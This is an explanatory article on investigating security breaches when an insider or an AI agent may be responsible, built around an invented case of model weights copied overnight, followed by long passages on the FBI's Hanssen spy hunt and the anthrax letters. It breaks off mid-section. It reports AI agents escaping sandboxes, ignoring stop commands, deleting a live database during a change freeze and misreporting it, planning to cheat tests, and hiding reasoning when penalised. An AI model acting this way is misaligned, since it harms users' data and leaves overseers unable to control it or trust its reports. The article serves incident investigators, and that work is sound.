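# Investigating security breaches when the culprit may be an insider or an AI system

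## How an investigation differs when an insider or an AI may be responsible

A security investigation tries to establish what happened in an incident, who or what did it, why it was possible and what has to change. An incident is an event in which someone or something broke a security boundary or a binding rule, whether or not harm followed. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a similarly broad definition that includes violations of an organisation's own security policy and imminent threats of such violations. Much investigative practice assumes an outside intruder, so it fits less well when the suspect is an insider, meaning a person or AI system that has legitimate access and can misuse it. Companies now also run AI agents, which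 are models that use tools over many steps, for example to run commands or browse. An agent often works with the access rights of the employee who started it.

In an invented case, a session opens at 23:10 on a Tuesday under an engineer's credentials at a company that builds AI models. Over the next six hours, it copies the weights of an unreleased model (the files of numbers that make up the trained system) to storage outside the company. A monitoring tool flags the traffic at 05:20. The engineer answers her phone at home and says she was asleep and had left an AI agent running under her account to tidy up test results overnight.

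### Who could have done it

By breakfast the company knows only that the engineer's account did the copying. An outsider may have stolen her credentials. The engineer may have done it herself, which would be disloyal behaviour, meaning that she knowingly acted against rules or interests that others trusted her to serve. The agent may have done it without anyone's instruction. People also call AI systems "disloyal", but the term then describes only their conduct and doesn't imply any inner feeling. Or the engineer and the agent may have acted together, with the agent doing the copying for her purposes. The agent would then be her collaborator, meaning any person, partner organisation or AI system that helps the one responsible, knowingly or not. A colleague who lent her a storage key, believing it was for a backup, would also be a collaborator.

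When an AI agent appears responsible for a breach, AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a June 2026 playbook by a practitioner who signs only as "ESI", asks investigators to keep five hypotheses open and write down what evidence would distinguish them. The first is a plain malfunction, which should leave error states and no sequence of steps toward a goal. The second is outside manipulation, which should leave planted instructions in the material the agent read (prompt injection). The third is a misaligned agent, one that tends to act against what its developers or users intend. It might work coherently over many steps toward an outcome nobody requested, conceal what it is doing, or carry on after correction. The fourth is operator error, which shows up as permissions wider than anyone intended. The fifth is that the report is wrong, and a person did what the agent is blamed for. The playbook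 describes itself as not yet battle-tested, but the list is a good guard against settling early on the explanation that feels right.

The agent responsible may also belong to another team. That team may have been running an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The agent under test may have escaped the sandbox and obtained the engineer's credentials. This belongs on the list of possible explanations because, in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

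### From the alarm to the remedy

An investigation involves detecting the breach, containing it, preserving evidence, building a timeline, identifying who or what was responsible, finding the root cause and applying a remedy. These stages overlap. In its guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel.

At detection, someone decides that an odd event is an incident, and someone sets the scope by choosing which dates, systems and questions the investigators may cover. A scope limited to one Tuesday night would leave out any smaller copies the same account made in March. Nelson and colleagues warn that if investigators search only superficially beyond the known targets, an incident can continue unnoticed elsewhere.

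Containment means stopping further harm by cutting access, halting runs or isolating systems, and it is when the company is most likely to ruin its own case. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) tells administrators not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting evidence, because much of it is in memory and the attacker may have altered the shutdown routine to erase more. Even unplugging the machine from the network can trigger a mechanism that wipes the disk. The problem is worse with an AI agent, because killing its process destroys the context window, the text the model has in view at that moment, which may be the only record of what it was working from. With a human suspect, the company loses secrecy instead, because locking an engineer's account alerts her that someone is looking.

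The AI Investigations playbook advises containing an agent with the mildest step that stops the harm. Responders first revoke the agent's keys and tokens at the services it uses. If that fails, they disconnect the network, then freeze the process with its memory intact, and kill it only as a last resort. Asking the agent to stop is no substitute for these steps. In February 2026, an agent built on the OpenClaw framework kept deleting a user's email despite repeated stop commands until the user killed the process at the machine. Nelson and colleagues describe diverting an attacker into a monitored environment to gather evidence, but they call the delay in containment potentially dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems in the meantime.

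Investigators first preserve the evidence that disappears fastest. Brezinski and Killalea put processor state and memory ahead of disks, and disks ahead of archives. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar order for AI systems, starting with the memory of the chips running the model and the context window, then logs, document stores and the agent's saved memory, and finally weights and training data. The paper offers this order as a framework that has not yet been evaluated across real investigations. It also notes that the first items in this order survive only if someone turned on recording beforehand. Microsoft notes that minimal logging and short retention, which companies rightly favour for privacy, leave less of this evidence.

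Preserved evidence needs a chain of custody, the documented history of who held it and who could have changed it. Brezinski and Killalea say the document must record who found and collected each item, where and when; who examined it; who kept it, during what period and how; and when and how it passed to someone else. Investigators usually also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can only show whether the file has changed since it was hashed. If the culprit edited the log at 05:00 and the security team hashed it at 09:00, the hash would match the altered log. In an insider case, the custody record therefore has to begin before collection and cover everyone who could write to the log while it was being recorded. The administrator who exports the log for the investigators should not be a suspect. Nelson and colleagues accept that most malware cases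 never need formal custody because nobody will go to court. A case that may end in a dismissal or a prosecution does need it, and nobody can add it afterwards.

Evidence that keeps changing is harder to preserve. A company can copy and hash a model's weights, but an agent's memory grows as it works, and a provider may update or retire a hosted model within weeks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed act and the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Without that link, an outside investigator may be examining a different system from the one that acted.

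Investigators build a timeline from the preserved material. For an agent, the timeline is based mainly on the transcript, which records the instructions, reasoning, actions and results of one run. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that an agent incident is a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads in which each step may look normal on its own. They also mention inconsistent clocks across parallel systems as an obstacle. If the storage server's clock is four minutes slow, the copying can seem to begin before the login that made it possible.

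Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an act. Investigators then trace the act from the outside storage to the session, from the session to a device, from the device to a person or a program, and from the program to whoever instructed it. Any of these links can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, proving that the session came from the engineer's laptop doesn't establish whether she, her AI agent or a remote intruder carried out the act.

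A root cause is a condition without which the incident would not have happened and whose removal would prevent a recurrence. Knowing that the agent copied the weights does not explain why a job that tidies test results could reach them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces such causes as a chain. System factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions, predispose an agent to fail. Contextual factors, such as a badly worded task or a planted web page, then trigger the failure, and a cognitive error, such as misreading a request, comes last. Microsoft cautions that investigating an AI incident may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect.

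The remedy follows from both findings. The company replaces credentials, tightens permissions and looks for anything the culprit left running, such as scheduled tasks, new accounts or further agents. It also has to decide how to treat the people involved. A just culture policy guides that decision by excusing honest errors, so that staff report them, and punishing reckless or deliberate violations.

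### Putting numbers on the suspects

Suppose that before reading any logs, the investigators assign prior probabilities of 0.4 to the outsider, 0.3 to the employee and 0.3 to the agent, leaving aside the engineer-and-agent pair for now. They then open the session log and find a command every two seconds for six hours without a break, 10,800 in all.

Such a log has a probability of 0.3 if an outsider was responsible, since an outsider might well have run a script. The probability is 0.05 for the employee, because a person at a keyboard pauses, mistypes and takes breaks, and 0.9 for an AI agent, because agents routinely work like this. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of the products, which is 0.405 here.

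| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of this log | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.120 | about 30% |
| Employee | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | about 4% |
| Agent | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.270 | about 67% |

The engineer looks nearly cleared almost entirely because of the 0.05 assigned to her. If she scripts her own jobs every day, 0.3 is a fairer figure for her too, and her probability goes back up to about 19%, with the outsider at 25% and the agent at 56%. The log also doesn't show whether she instructed the agent, because the agent would keep the same two-second intervals either way. If the investigators had set aside a third of the agent's prior for the two acting together, and kept her figure at 0.05, that pair would now be at about 22% and the agent alone at 44%, the same ratio as in the priors.

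Now suppose that whoever did it could write to the log. The outsider or the engineer could have faked a machine-like rhythm to implicate the agent, and the agent could have left its real rhythm in place or invented another. If each of them would have produced this exact log with the same probability, say 0.5, multiplying that by the priors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Dividing these by their sum gives the priors again, and any other shared probability would cancel in the same way. The investigators would therefore have learned nothing about who was responsible from the log's ten thousand lines.

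Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. If forgery has an even chance under every explanation, each likelihood becomes the average of its old value and 0.5, and the posteriors are roughly 35%, 18% and 46%. Forgery may also be more likely under some explanations than others. If only storage administrators could edit the log and the engineer is not one, a forged log counts in her favour. Investigators may well learn more from an afternoon finding out who could write to the file than from a week reading it.

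### What an accident inquiry takes for granted

People who investigate a derailment or a drug mix-up on a hospital ward can usually assume that most witnesses are trying to be honest, however frightened or mistaken, and that the records are intact, because nobody involved had both a reason and a way to alter them. Mistakes are then unrelated to each other. One witness misremembers the time, another the colour of the signal, and a third account or an instrument reading corrects them. When the suspect is an insider or an AI system, the false statements and missing log entries all lead away from the same person or system, so collecting more of the same kind of evidence makes the wrong answer look more certain.

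Investigators cannot assume that witnesses are honest, because any of the engineer's colleagues may be the culprit or a collaborator. The culprit may even be the most helpful witness. Honest colleagues can also repeat a false story they heard from someone they trust. In each interview, the person interviewed learns what the investigators know and don't know.

Records can be inadequate even when nobody has tampered with them. An insider knows which systems keep no logs and how long the others keep theirs, so they may only need to wait for the evidence to be deleted. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's minimum retention period of six months could run out before anyone recognises a compromise built up in small steps. Programs on the suspect machine may also have been altered, which is why Brezinski and Killalea told investigators to bring their own on read-only media. When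 an AI agent is involved, the site AI Investigations recommends establishing early whether it could write to its own record. The site's reference case is from July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes, wrongly stated that nobody could restore it, and fabricated records.

Investigators should therefore look for records outside the suspect's reach. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly sending log data to a small number of separate servers. In the invented case, the outside storage provider, the phone network and the engineer's door lock all keep records that neither the engineer nor her agent administers. Methods from accident investigation still help with finding root causes, and Ezell and colleagues use methods from aviation and other fields in their framework. AI Investigations argues that this framework leaves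 out goal-directed conduct. It names the insider-threat research of CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, as the closest existing model, though one that still needs adapting to AI.

### A person and an agent as suspects

A human insider's motive usually leaves traces away from the scene, such as debts, a grievance or a job offer from a competitor. An AI agent has no finances to examine, so investigators ask instead which instruction, training or input produced the behaviour. Part of the answer may lie in the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. This text can be very explicit. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought laid out a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its tests. But the chain of thought may not reflect what drives the behaviour, and they also report a finding that penalising models for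 such reasoning can lead them to hide the conduct. Investigators therefore need to know how the developer trained the model before they decide how far to rely on its reasoning.

People forget within days and adjust their recollections to one another's, so the AI Investigations playbook has witnesses write their accounts separately, before they talk and if possible before they read the agent's output. A complete transcript of the agent's run is better than any human memory. Without one, the agent's side of the events may be unrecoverable, because a fresh copy of the model retains nothing from the earlier run. In long runs, information can also be lost through compaction, the automatic shortening of older text to make room for new. The usual explanation of the OpenClaw deletions is that compaction dropped the user's instruction not to act, but this is the user's own reconstruction, and nobody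 else has examined it.

An agent is easier to interview than an engineer, who can refuse to talk, hire a lawyer or contradict herself, but the fluent explanation it gives on request may be unreliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that training rewards fluent and knowledgeable text rather than faithful reports of internal computation, that the answers shift with the wording of the question, and that a capable enough model might misreport strategically.

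*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well twelve models and model variants could predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure and breaking policy. Plain self-reports scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no agreement with actual behaviour and 1 means perfect agreement. Models given their own behavioural record scored 0.19, while a different model given the same record scored 0.28. Self-reports also understated harmful behaviour. The result applies only partly to investigations, which need explanations of past actions rather than forecasts, but it still suggests giving the transcript to an outside reader before questioning the suspect.

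Other results are more hopeful. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that planted known representations inside models and checked the models' reports against them. It concludes that models can sometimes answer accurately about their internal states, though it is unclear how far this holds in natural conditions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) separates faithful from unfaithful self-reports by the structure of the computation, but only in a restricted setting with models trained for the purpose. A method like that could one day let investigators check an agent's statement in a way they have never been able to check a person's. For now, an agent's explanation is evidence to test against records the agent could not have written.

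The engineer can have an alibi but a model cannot, because hundreds of copies may be running at once. Investigators have to establish which run did the copying and whether the tendency belongs to the model as a whole. If it does, every other copy is suspect too, including any that the security team is using to read the logs. With the right version of the model, investigators can run it again under altered conditions, which they can't do with a person. The same prompt may give a different result the next day, however, so the test shows how often the model behaves a certain way rather than exactly what happened in the original run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the evidence best able to explain an AI incident usually sits with the developer, out of reach of whoever was harmed first. In the invented case, the developer is the engineer's employer, which has the weights, the logs and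 a strong interest in the outcome of the inquiry.

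## Robert Hanssen and the FBI's search for a spy in its own ranks

Robert Hanssen became an FBI agent in January 1976 and sold secrets to Soviet and later Russian intelligence, with long breaks, from November 1979 until his colleagues arrested him on 18 February 2001. He spent most of his career in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that looks for foreign spies. In the 1990s, FBI counterintelligence was searching for a mole, a spy inside an American agency, and spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer before learning that the mole was Hanssen.

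Two official reviews followed. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) deals mainly with security. It came from the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, chaired by William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the CIA. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, deals with the search itself. The office's investigators went through more than 368,000 pages and interviewed Hanssen at length. Their full report is secret, and the public summary does not name the CIA officer, Brian Kelley. Most of the detail here about his treatment comes from CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, in which he and his lawyer gave their side and the head of the investigation gave his.

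### The losses that started the search

In 1985 and 1986, the FBI and the CIA lost nearly every important human source they had against the Soviet Union. Two of them, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, were KGB officers working for the FBI. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, betrayed both in June 1985, and Hanssen confirmed their names to the KGB that October. The Soviets executed Motorin and Martynov. Because Ames and Hanssen had given away the same people, catching one spy could seem to explain losses that the other had also caused.

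After learning of the two arrests in late 1986, the FBI asked six people to find out how the Soviets had identified the officers and whether someone at the FBI was responsible. An inquiry like this starts with a list of everyone who had access to the case. The six could not make one, because the FBI kept poor track of its documents and staff shared cases with people who had no need to know about them. They therefore investigated nobody, and in September 1987 they reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. They had no good way of finding such evidence, and they never established how the Soviets had learned the names.

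Two further studies came no closer to finding the spy. One team worked through old allegations in chronological order, and by late 1988 it had analysed leads only from the 1950s and 1960s. The FBI dropped the project in summer 1989, before the team reached the years when the losses occurred. The other team examined more than 50 FBI operations that had gone wrong since 1986. In November 1988 it suggested that a spy at the CIA was the more likely explanation, although Hanssen had betrayed most of the significant operations it examined.

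In August 1987 Hanssen returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit as a supervisor, a post he found "overwhelmingly attractive" because of its broad access. According to the Webster Commission, he then gave the KGB a comprehensive review of suspected Soviet penetrations of American intelligence, whose cover sheet restricted it to people with a strict need to know. Popular accounts often add that the FBI had assigned Hanssen to study suspected penetrations, so that he was in effect looking for himself, but the Inspector General's public summary mentions no such assignment. Whether or not he had worked on the review, the KGB could now see how much the FBI knew about the KGB's spies.

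In 1991 the CIA and FBI formed a joint team, the Special Investigations Unit. Its final report, in March 1993, concluded that the KGB had a spy in the CIA who had started in 1985, and listed 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations. Ames was on the list. The team had compelling evidence against him but did not single him out in the report. There was no comparable list of FBI employees. After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI began looking for another mole, who was reportedly even more damaging.

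### How the wrong suspect held

Kelley had exposed Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. Someone told the Soviets about the investigation, they warned Bloch, and the case collapsed. Kelley came under suspicion for the leak. He told CBS News that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the investigation, and that the investigators eliminated everyone but him. Their process of elimination failed because they left out the people at the FBI who knew, including Hanssen, who had told the KGB.

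The Inspector General accepted that Kelley was an understandable first choice, given what the FBI knew then. The investigators' worse mistake was to decide early on that the mole worked at the CIA and never reopen the question. They were also surer than their evidence warranted because they believed that an objective and scientific process had identified Kelley, when that process compared only CIA officers and so could only have picked a CIA officer.

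The investigators also had a good profile of the mole, but they were trying to fit it to Kelley, the wrong man. In February 1999 they asked Kathleen Hunt, a long-serving CIA officer who knew Kelley, whether he talked about diamonds, went to strip clubs or looked at pornography on the Internet. Hanssen had taken diamonds from the KGB, went to strip clubs and visited pornographic sites under his own name.

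The FBI then tried to trap Kelley by inventing a defector and telling him he had to take a polygraph test to join the case. He passed. According to his lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators concluded that he was an "ice man" who could beat the machine. Polygraphs are unreliable, so his pass perhaps deserved little weight, but it could count as evidence against him only if spies pass more often than innocent people do. In that case, failing the test would have been evidence in his favour.

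Next, an FBI agent posing as a Russian intelligence officer came to Kelley's door, offered him a passport and told him to be at a metro station the following night. Kelley reported the visit the next morning to a senior FBI official, who was running the hunt. The investigators decided that he had seen through the trick. This was slightly better reasoning, since a careful spy might well report such a visit. But an innocent officer would almost certainly report it, so the report should still have made them less suspicious of him.

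When FBI investigators searched the suspect's house, they found a hand-drawn map of Nottoway Park in Vienna, Virginia, where the FBI had seen Russian officers operating. They thought the marks on it showed where he left documents, but the marks were his jogging routes. It had also seemed significant that he lived a tenth of a mile from the park, but Hanssen lived even closer.

In August 1999 investigators brought Kelley to CIA headquarters, showed him the map, now stamped "secret", and told him they knew his KGB code name. Until then he hadn't known he was a suspect. The CIA suspended him with pay, for 21 months according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. Investigators told his daughter, who also worked at the CIA, in an interview room that her father was a spy. A former CIA officer writes for ClearanceJobs that the same hunt also removed him and several colleagues from their posts.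 Prosecutors charged none of them.

### Who could have objected

CBS News reported that eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley. Several senior FBI managers also doubted the case, but they deferred to the agents working on it. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report asking whether it could prosecute Kelley. The report presented him as a major KGB mole and gave no hint of these doubts. The managers were counting on prosecutors to stop the case for lack of evidence, but the FBI was leaving out the weaknesses and setbacks that the prosecutors needed to know about.

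The CIA's investigators might have corrected the error, but the FBI did not treat them as equals. It did not keep them informed about espionage cases outside the CIA, including that of Earl Pitts, an FBI agent whom it arrested in 1996 for selling secrets to the Russians. This made it harder for them to see that the spy might work for the FBI.

The Justice Department lawyers who prepared the FBI's applications for secret surveillance were too busy to question what agents told them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) describes applications that omitted critical facts. The department's espionage prosecutors had even less influence, because the FBI and the surveillance lawyers believed the law barred prosecutors from advising on a spy case until a prosecution was almost certain.

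David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads and the lost cases pointed to the CIA, and that whenever his team looked at the FBI, the evidence led back to the CIA. He said he would do nothing differently, and that Hanssen's arrest proved the hunt had never stopped with Kelley. He is probably right about the early leads. But the Inspector General found that, before the FBI identified Hanssen, it had not opened even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee in its search for this mole, so Szady's team can't have looked very far into the FBI.

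### The warnings about Hanssen

In August 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. He told a supervisor in Chicago about this and his other concerns. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the Inspector General concluded that Wauck had said enough to warrant a follow-up. The supervisor dismissed Wauck's concerns, partly because no procedure required him to pass them on.

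In 1992 Hanssen broke into the computer of the head of the FBI's Soviet intelligence section and copied a classified document. He grew nervous and reported the intrusion himself, saying he had done it to show that security was poor. Nobody questioned this. Five years later, FBI debriefers asked Pitts, a convicted spy, whether he knew of other spies. According to the Webster Commission, Pitts said that he did not know of any for certain, but had heard that Hanssen had hacked into an FBI computer. The FBI did not follow this up because it already knew about the intrusion, though only as a lapse in computer security. It should have looked at the intrusion again, because a convicted spy had now mentioned it when asked about other spies.

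The FBI received an even more direct warning in July 1993, after Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent. The officer refused his package, and the Russian government protested, stating that the man had called himself a disaffected FBI agent. The FBI opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed on the FBI's own computer system, but it failed to identify him.

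The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen's background only once in 25 years, in 1996. One reference mentioned money troubles, another said his wife's family was wealthy, and a third said he was friends with a Soviet defector. The investigators, mostly retired agents on contract, resolved none of these points. During his posting to the State Department, which began in 1995, FBI technicians found a password-breaking program on his computer. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and he faced no consequences.

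Pitts had extraordinary access to FBI secrets, yet the Soviets showed little interest in most of them. Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, concluded that they already had someone better placed. When he raised this in February 1999, he says, he was told that the FBI was 99.9 percent sure it had no spy, and he could not get the files he needed to go further. The CIA may have had a similar lead much earlier. The Intercept (2022) reports former CIA officer Robert Baer's claim that a Russian source had described two moles, one in the CIA and one in the FBI. This is Baer's account alone, but the Inspector General also found that the FBI had information suggesting its mole might be an FBI employee.

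Szady answered that hacking into a computer or paying $75,000 for home improvements does not make anyone a spy. That is true of each fact alone, but nobody could easily consider them together. Wauck's report went no further than Chicago, managers at headquarters knew about the intrusion, and a security official had accepted the story about the printer. None of Hanssen's security violations was in his personnel or security file. If the FBI had kept this information in one place and compared it with a list of its own people who knew about Bloch, Hanssen would have been hard to overlook.

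In the spring of 1999, Hanssen found records of the search for the mole in the Automated Case Support system, the FBI's main case database, because agents had uploaded documents that should have stayed out of it. Within a day he had the name of the CIA suspect. He contacted the Russians again, in July according to the Inspector General or October according to the Webster Commission, partly for money and partly to warn them and "save" the suspect. He later worked out that the FBI had closed the case, because the file recorded the removal of surveillance devices from the suspect's home and then had no further entries.

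He also searched the database repeatedly for his own name, his address and the places where he left documents. The system logged these searches, and he apparently lacked the administrator's access that might have let him alter the log. The searches would have been very hard for him to explain, but nobody read the log because the FBI only reviewed such logs after an allegation of wrongdoing.

### The file from Moscow

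The investigators eventually spread word in Moscow that the United States would pay well for information, hoping to complete the case against Kelley. In late 2000 they obtained a Russian intelligence file with a recording of the mole talking to his handler. Someone who was in the room told CBS News that the voice was clearly not Kelley's. The investigators most committed to the case replied that Kelley was too clever to make the call himself and must have used an intermediary. Then someone from the FBI recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

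From there the FBI handled the case well. It offered Hanssen a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him without alerting him, and he started on 13 January 2001. On 12 February agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him, and six days later they arrested him after he left a package at another site. He pleaded guilty that July and received a life sentence in May 2002. The FBI cleared Kelley, who went back to the CIA to teach other spy catchers about the mistakes in the case.

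### Whether an agency can investigate itself

According to the Inspector General, the FBI was reluctant to consider itself as the source of a leak unless it had a lead to a specific employee. The historian David Wise went further, saying in a quote published by The Week that "They couldn't conceive it was one of their own." That is a little too simple, because the FBI had caught Pitts and, decades earlier, had run a long hunt for a spy in its own ranks. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy* describes how that hunt cast a shadow over hundreds of agents' careers, which would have given anyone who remembered it a reason not to start another.

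Insiders also had most of the important information. Wauck knew about the cash because he was family, and Pitts had heard about the intrusion as a colleague. Kimmel could tell what the Soviets had failed to ask for because he knew what Pitts could have given them. After Hanssen disclosed secrets to a Soviet defector in the late 1980s, his colleagues quietly tried to restrict his access. Identifying the voice on the recording also took an insider, because an outside team could have established that it wasn't Kelley's but might not have known whose it was.

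The Inspector General's success doesn't prove that outsiders would have found Hanssen in 1995. The reviewers already knew he was the spy, and he was cooperating. Outsiders in 1995 would have been hampered by the same missing access lists as the 1987 task force. Coming from another organisation is also not enough. The CIA helped to compile a list of suspects that included no FBI employees.

An outsider with very little inside knowledge could have asked why there were no FBI names on that list and insisted on an answer. So it goes too far to say that an agency cannot investigate itself. The agency may well have to supply most of the evidence, but it should not have the last word on who counts as a suspect or which doubts reach the prosecutors.

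### What the FBI changed

Several of the Inspector General's 21 recommendations follow this division of labour. The Inspector General called for a permanent unit to investigate whether someone had penetrated the FBI, a senior official from the CIA or another intelligence agency inside the section that investigates espionage, and full participation by prosecutors once a particular person is under suspicion. The Inspector General also called for rules on when employees must step aside from a case, and for supervisors to stop deferring to their agents. By the time these recommendations were made, the FBI was already pursuing another innocent man, Steven Hatfill, over the anthrax letters.

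Both reviews recommended financial disclosure, polygraph tests, and a central record of security violations. The Webster Commission also wanted an independent security office reporting to the FBI's director, because eight headquarters divisions and 56 field offices shared security work. The Inspector General asked for audits to catch employees checking whether they were under investigation.

By September 2007 the FBI had done much but not all of this. According to the Inspector General's follow-up, the FBI had a new unit to collect reports of security violations, and the number of people subject to mandatory security polygraphs rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005. The FBI had also created a penetration unit, but gave it two other programmes to oversee and disagreed that penetration should be its only work. There was only a verbal agreement on a CIA official for the espionage section.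 The FBI still had no fully working central store of damaging information about employees. It had abandoned the planned replacement for its case database in January 2005, and staff could still walk out of headquarters with classified documents.

By then, the case of Leandro Aragoncillo had already tested the reforms. Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst in New Jersey, was giving documents to current and former officials in the Philippines. He had passed a polygraph before the FBI hired him. In November 2004 a colleague saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted in search results on his screen. She knew that his group worked on terrorism, and she reported what she had seen the same day. The security officer noted that people had become more careful since Hanssen. He told her he doubted there was a problem, because Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and he thought nobody would misuse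 the database so publicly.

The officer did not think to check the search log. In March 2005 the office reported Aragoncillo again, for involving himself in an associate's immigration case, and the FBI treated it as ordinary misconduct. No one audited his searches until that summer. The penetration unit began coordinating an espionage investigation the day the results came in. The criminal complaint listed 101 sensitive documents he had downloaded and printed.

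## The anthrax letters and the expert who became a suspect

Seven months after the FBI arrested Hanssen, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. At least five envelopes went out in two mailings, in September and October 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI asked for help from the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, a laboratory in Frederick, Maryland, where scientists test anthrax vaccines. Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax there since 1980, examined some of the spores for the investigators. The FBI eventually concluded that he had made the spores and mailed the letters.

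Ivins died on 29 July 2008 after an overdose, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. No court tested the case against him, so his guilt remains the FBI's conclusion. The fullest account of that case is the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), titled after the FBI's name for the investigation. The FBI also asked outside scientists to check its laboratory work. They reported their findings in the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) and offered no view on anyone's guilt.

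Unlike Hanssen, who had to spy on the search for him, Ivins joined the investigation at the investigators' invitation. They had few other people to ask. When they wanted to know who could make spores this pure, a microbiologist at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, could name only about a dozen researchers. Martin Hugh-Jones, who also studied anthrax, said of the culprit, "One of us knows him," in the Wall Street Journal in December 2001.

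### Examining the evidence at a suspect laboratory

The spores in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The Army institute received the original sample, and every other laboratory that held the strain had obtained it from there, directly or indirectly. The investigators doubted that the official register of anthrax laboratories was complete, so they drew up their own list from transfer records, the inventories of more than 100 high-containment laboratories, interviews and scientific papers. The list had 15 American laboratories and three foreign ones, though the National Research Council could not confirm that it was complete. The FBI had been unable to make this kind of access list in 1987.

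The Army institute was on the list and was also handling the evidence. One of its divisions analysed the powder from the letter to Senator Tom Daschle, with help from Ivins's junior technician. One of its laboratories received samples for the FBI's collection of Ames cultures, including samples from the institute's own scientists.

Ivins gave the FBI opinions from the start. In October 2001 he told agents that the spores in the letters were not "garage" spores and that whoever made them had probably used professional techniques. The Department of Justice later cited this opinion as part of the case against him. In January 2002 he gave agents sketches and photographs to show that a former colleague's cultures looked like the spores in the letters and that his own did not. He may have believed this, since he thought his way of growing spores kept out the odd-looking variants that others had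 seen in the letters. He may also have been steering the investigation towards someone else. The FBI could not tell which by asking him, and he knew which cultures were his when he compared them.

Ivins also interfered with a possible crime scene. In December 2001 he swabbed the office he shared with two technicians, without permission, found signs of anthrax, cleaned the affected surfaces and told only one of the technicians. In April 2002 he swabbed again, although his supervisor had told him not to do so without approval. Twenty of his swabs carried the Ames strain. An Army health team then took 1,074 samples around the building and confirmed virulent anthrax in two. The FBI inferred that Ivins knew where to look because he had caused the contamination. He said that he had pressed harder with his swabs and chosen dusty places, and that his junior technician might have carried spores back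 from her work on the Daschle letter. That explanation would have been much easier to check if the letter had gone to a laboratory where none of the suspects worked.

### Steven Hatfill

Steven Hatfill, who had done research at the institute from 1997 to 1999, was the best-known suspect for several years. Eight people gave his name to the FBI in the first four months. He had boasted to colleagues that he knew how to weaponise anthrax, and he had commissioned a report on the effects of an anthrax letter. He had refilled a prescription for Cipro, an antibiotic used against inhaled anthrax, two days before each mailing. Agents who searched his flat in June 2002 found instructions for producing anthrax and a powder that simulates it.

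These facts had ordinary explanations, though together they looked damning. Hatfill was treating a persistent sinus and bronchial infection. Biodefence researchers commonly wrote attack scenarios for training, including attacks by post. Someone whose job is to imagine attacks will own a lot of material that looks like preparation for one, so the investigators needed to compare Hatfill with other biodefence researchers rather than with the general public.

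In August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, publicly called Hatfill a "person of interest". The phrase has no legal definition, so Hatfill had no charge to answer and there was no procedure for withdrawing the label. Louisiana State University dismissed him the following month, and he spent years under surveillance and in the news. He sued the government in 2003. In June 2008 the Justice Department settled for about $5.8 million, roughly half as an annuity over 20 years, without admitting liability.

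The Department of Justice maintains that its investigators never focused only on Hatfill. They had about 30 agents and inspectors, and they kept pursuing the genetic work that later helped to clear him. This was better than the hunt for Brian Kelley, in which the FBI opened no inquiry into its own staff. But the weakness of the evidence against Hatfill should have been enough to clear him, and he still had to wait until investigators traced the spores to a flask he could not have reached.

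### From odd colonies to a single flask

The genetic work began by accident in November 2001, when a technician left spores from the letters to grow for longer than usual and noticed that a small share of the colonies differed from the rest in texture, colour and growth. A colony is a visible spot of bacteria descended from a single cell, so one that looks different may have grown from a cell with a mutation.

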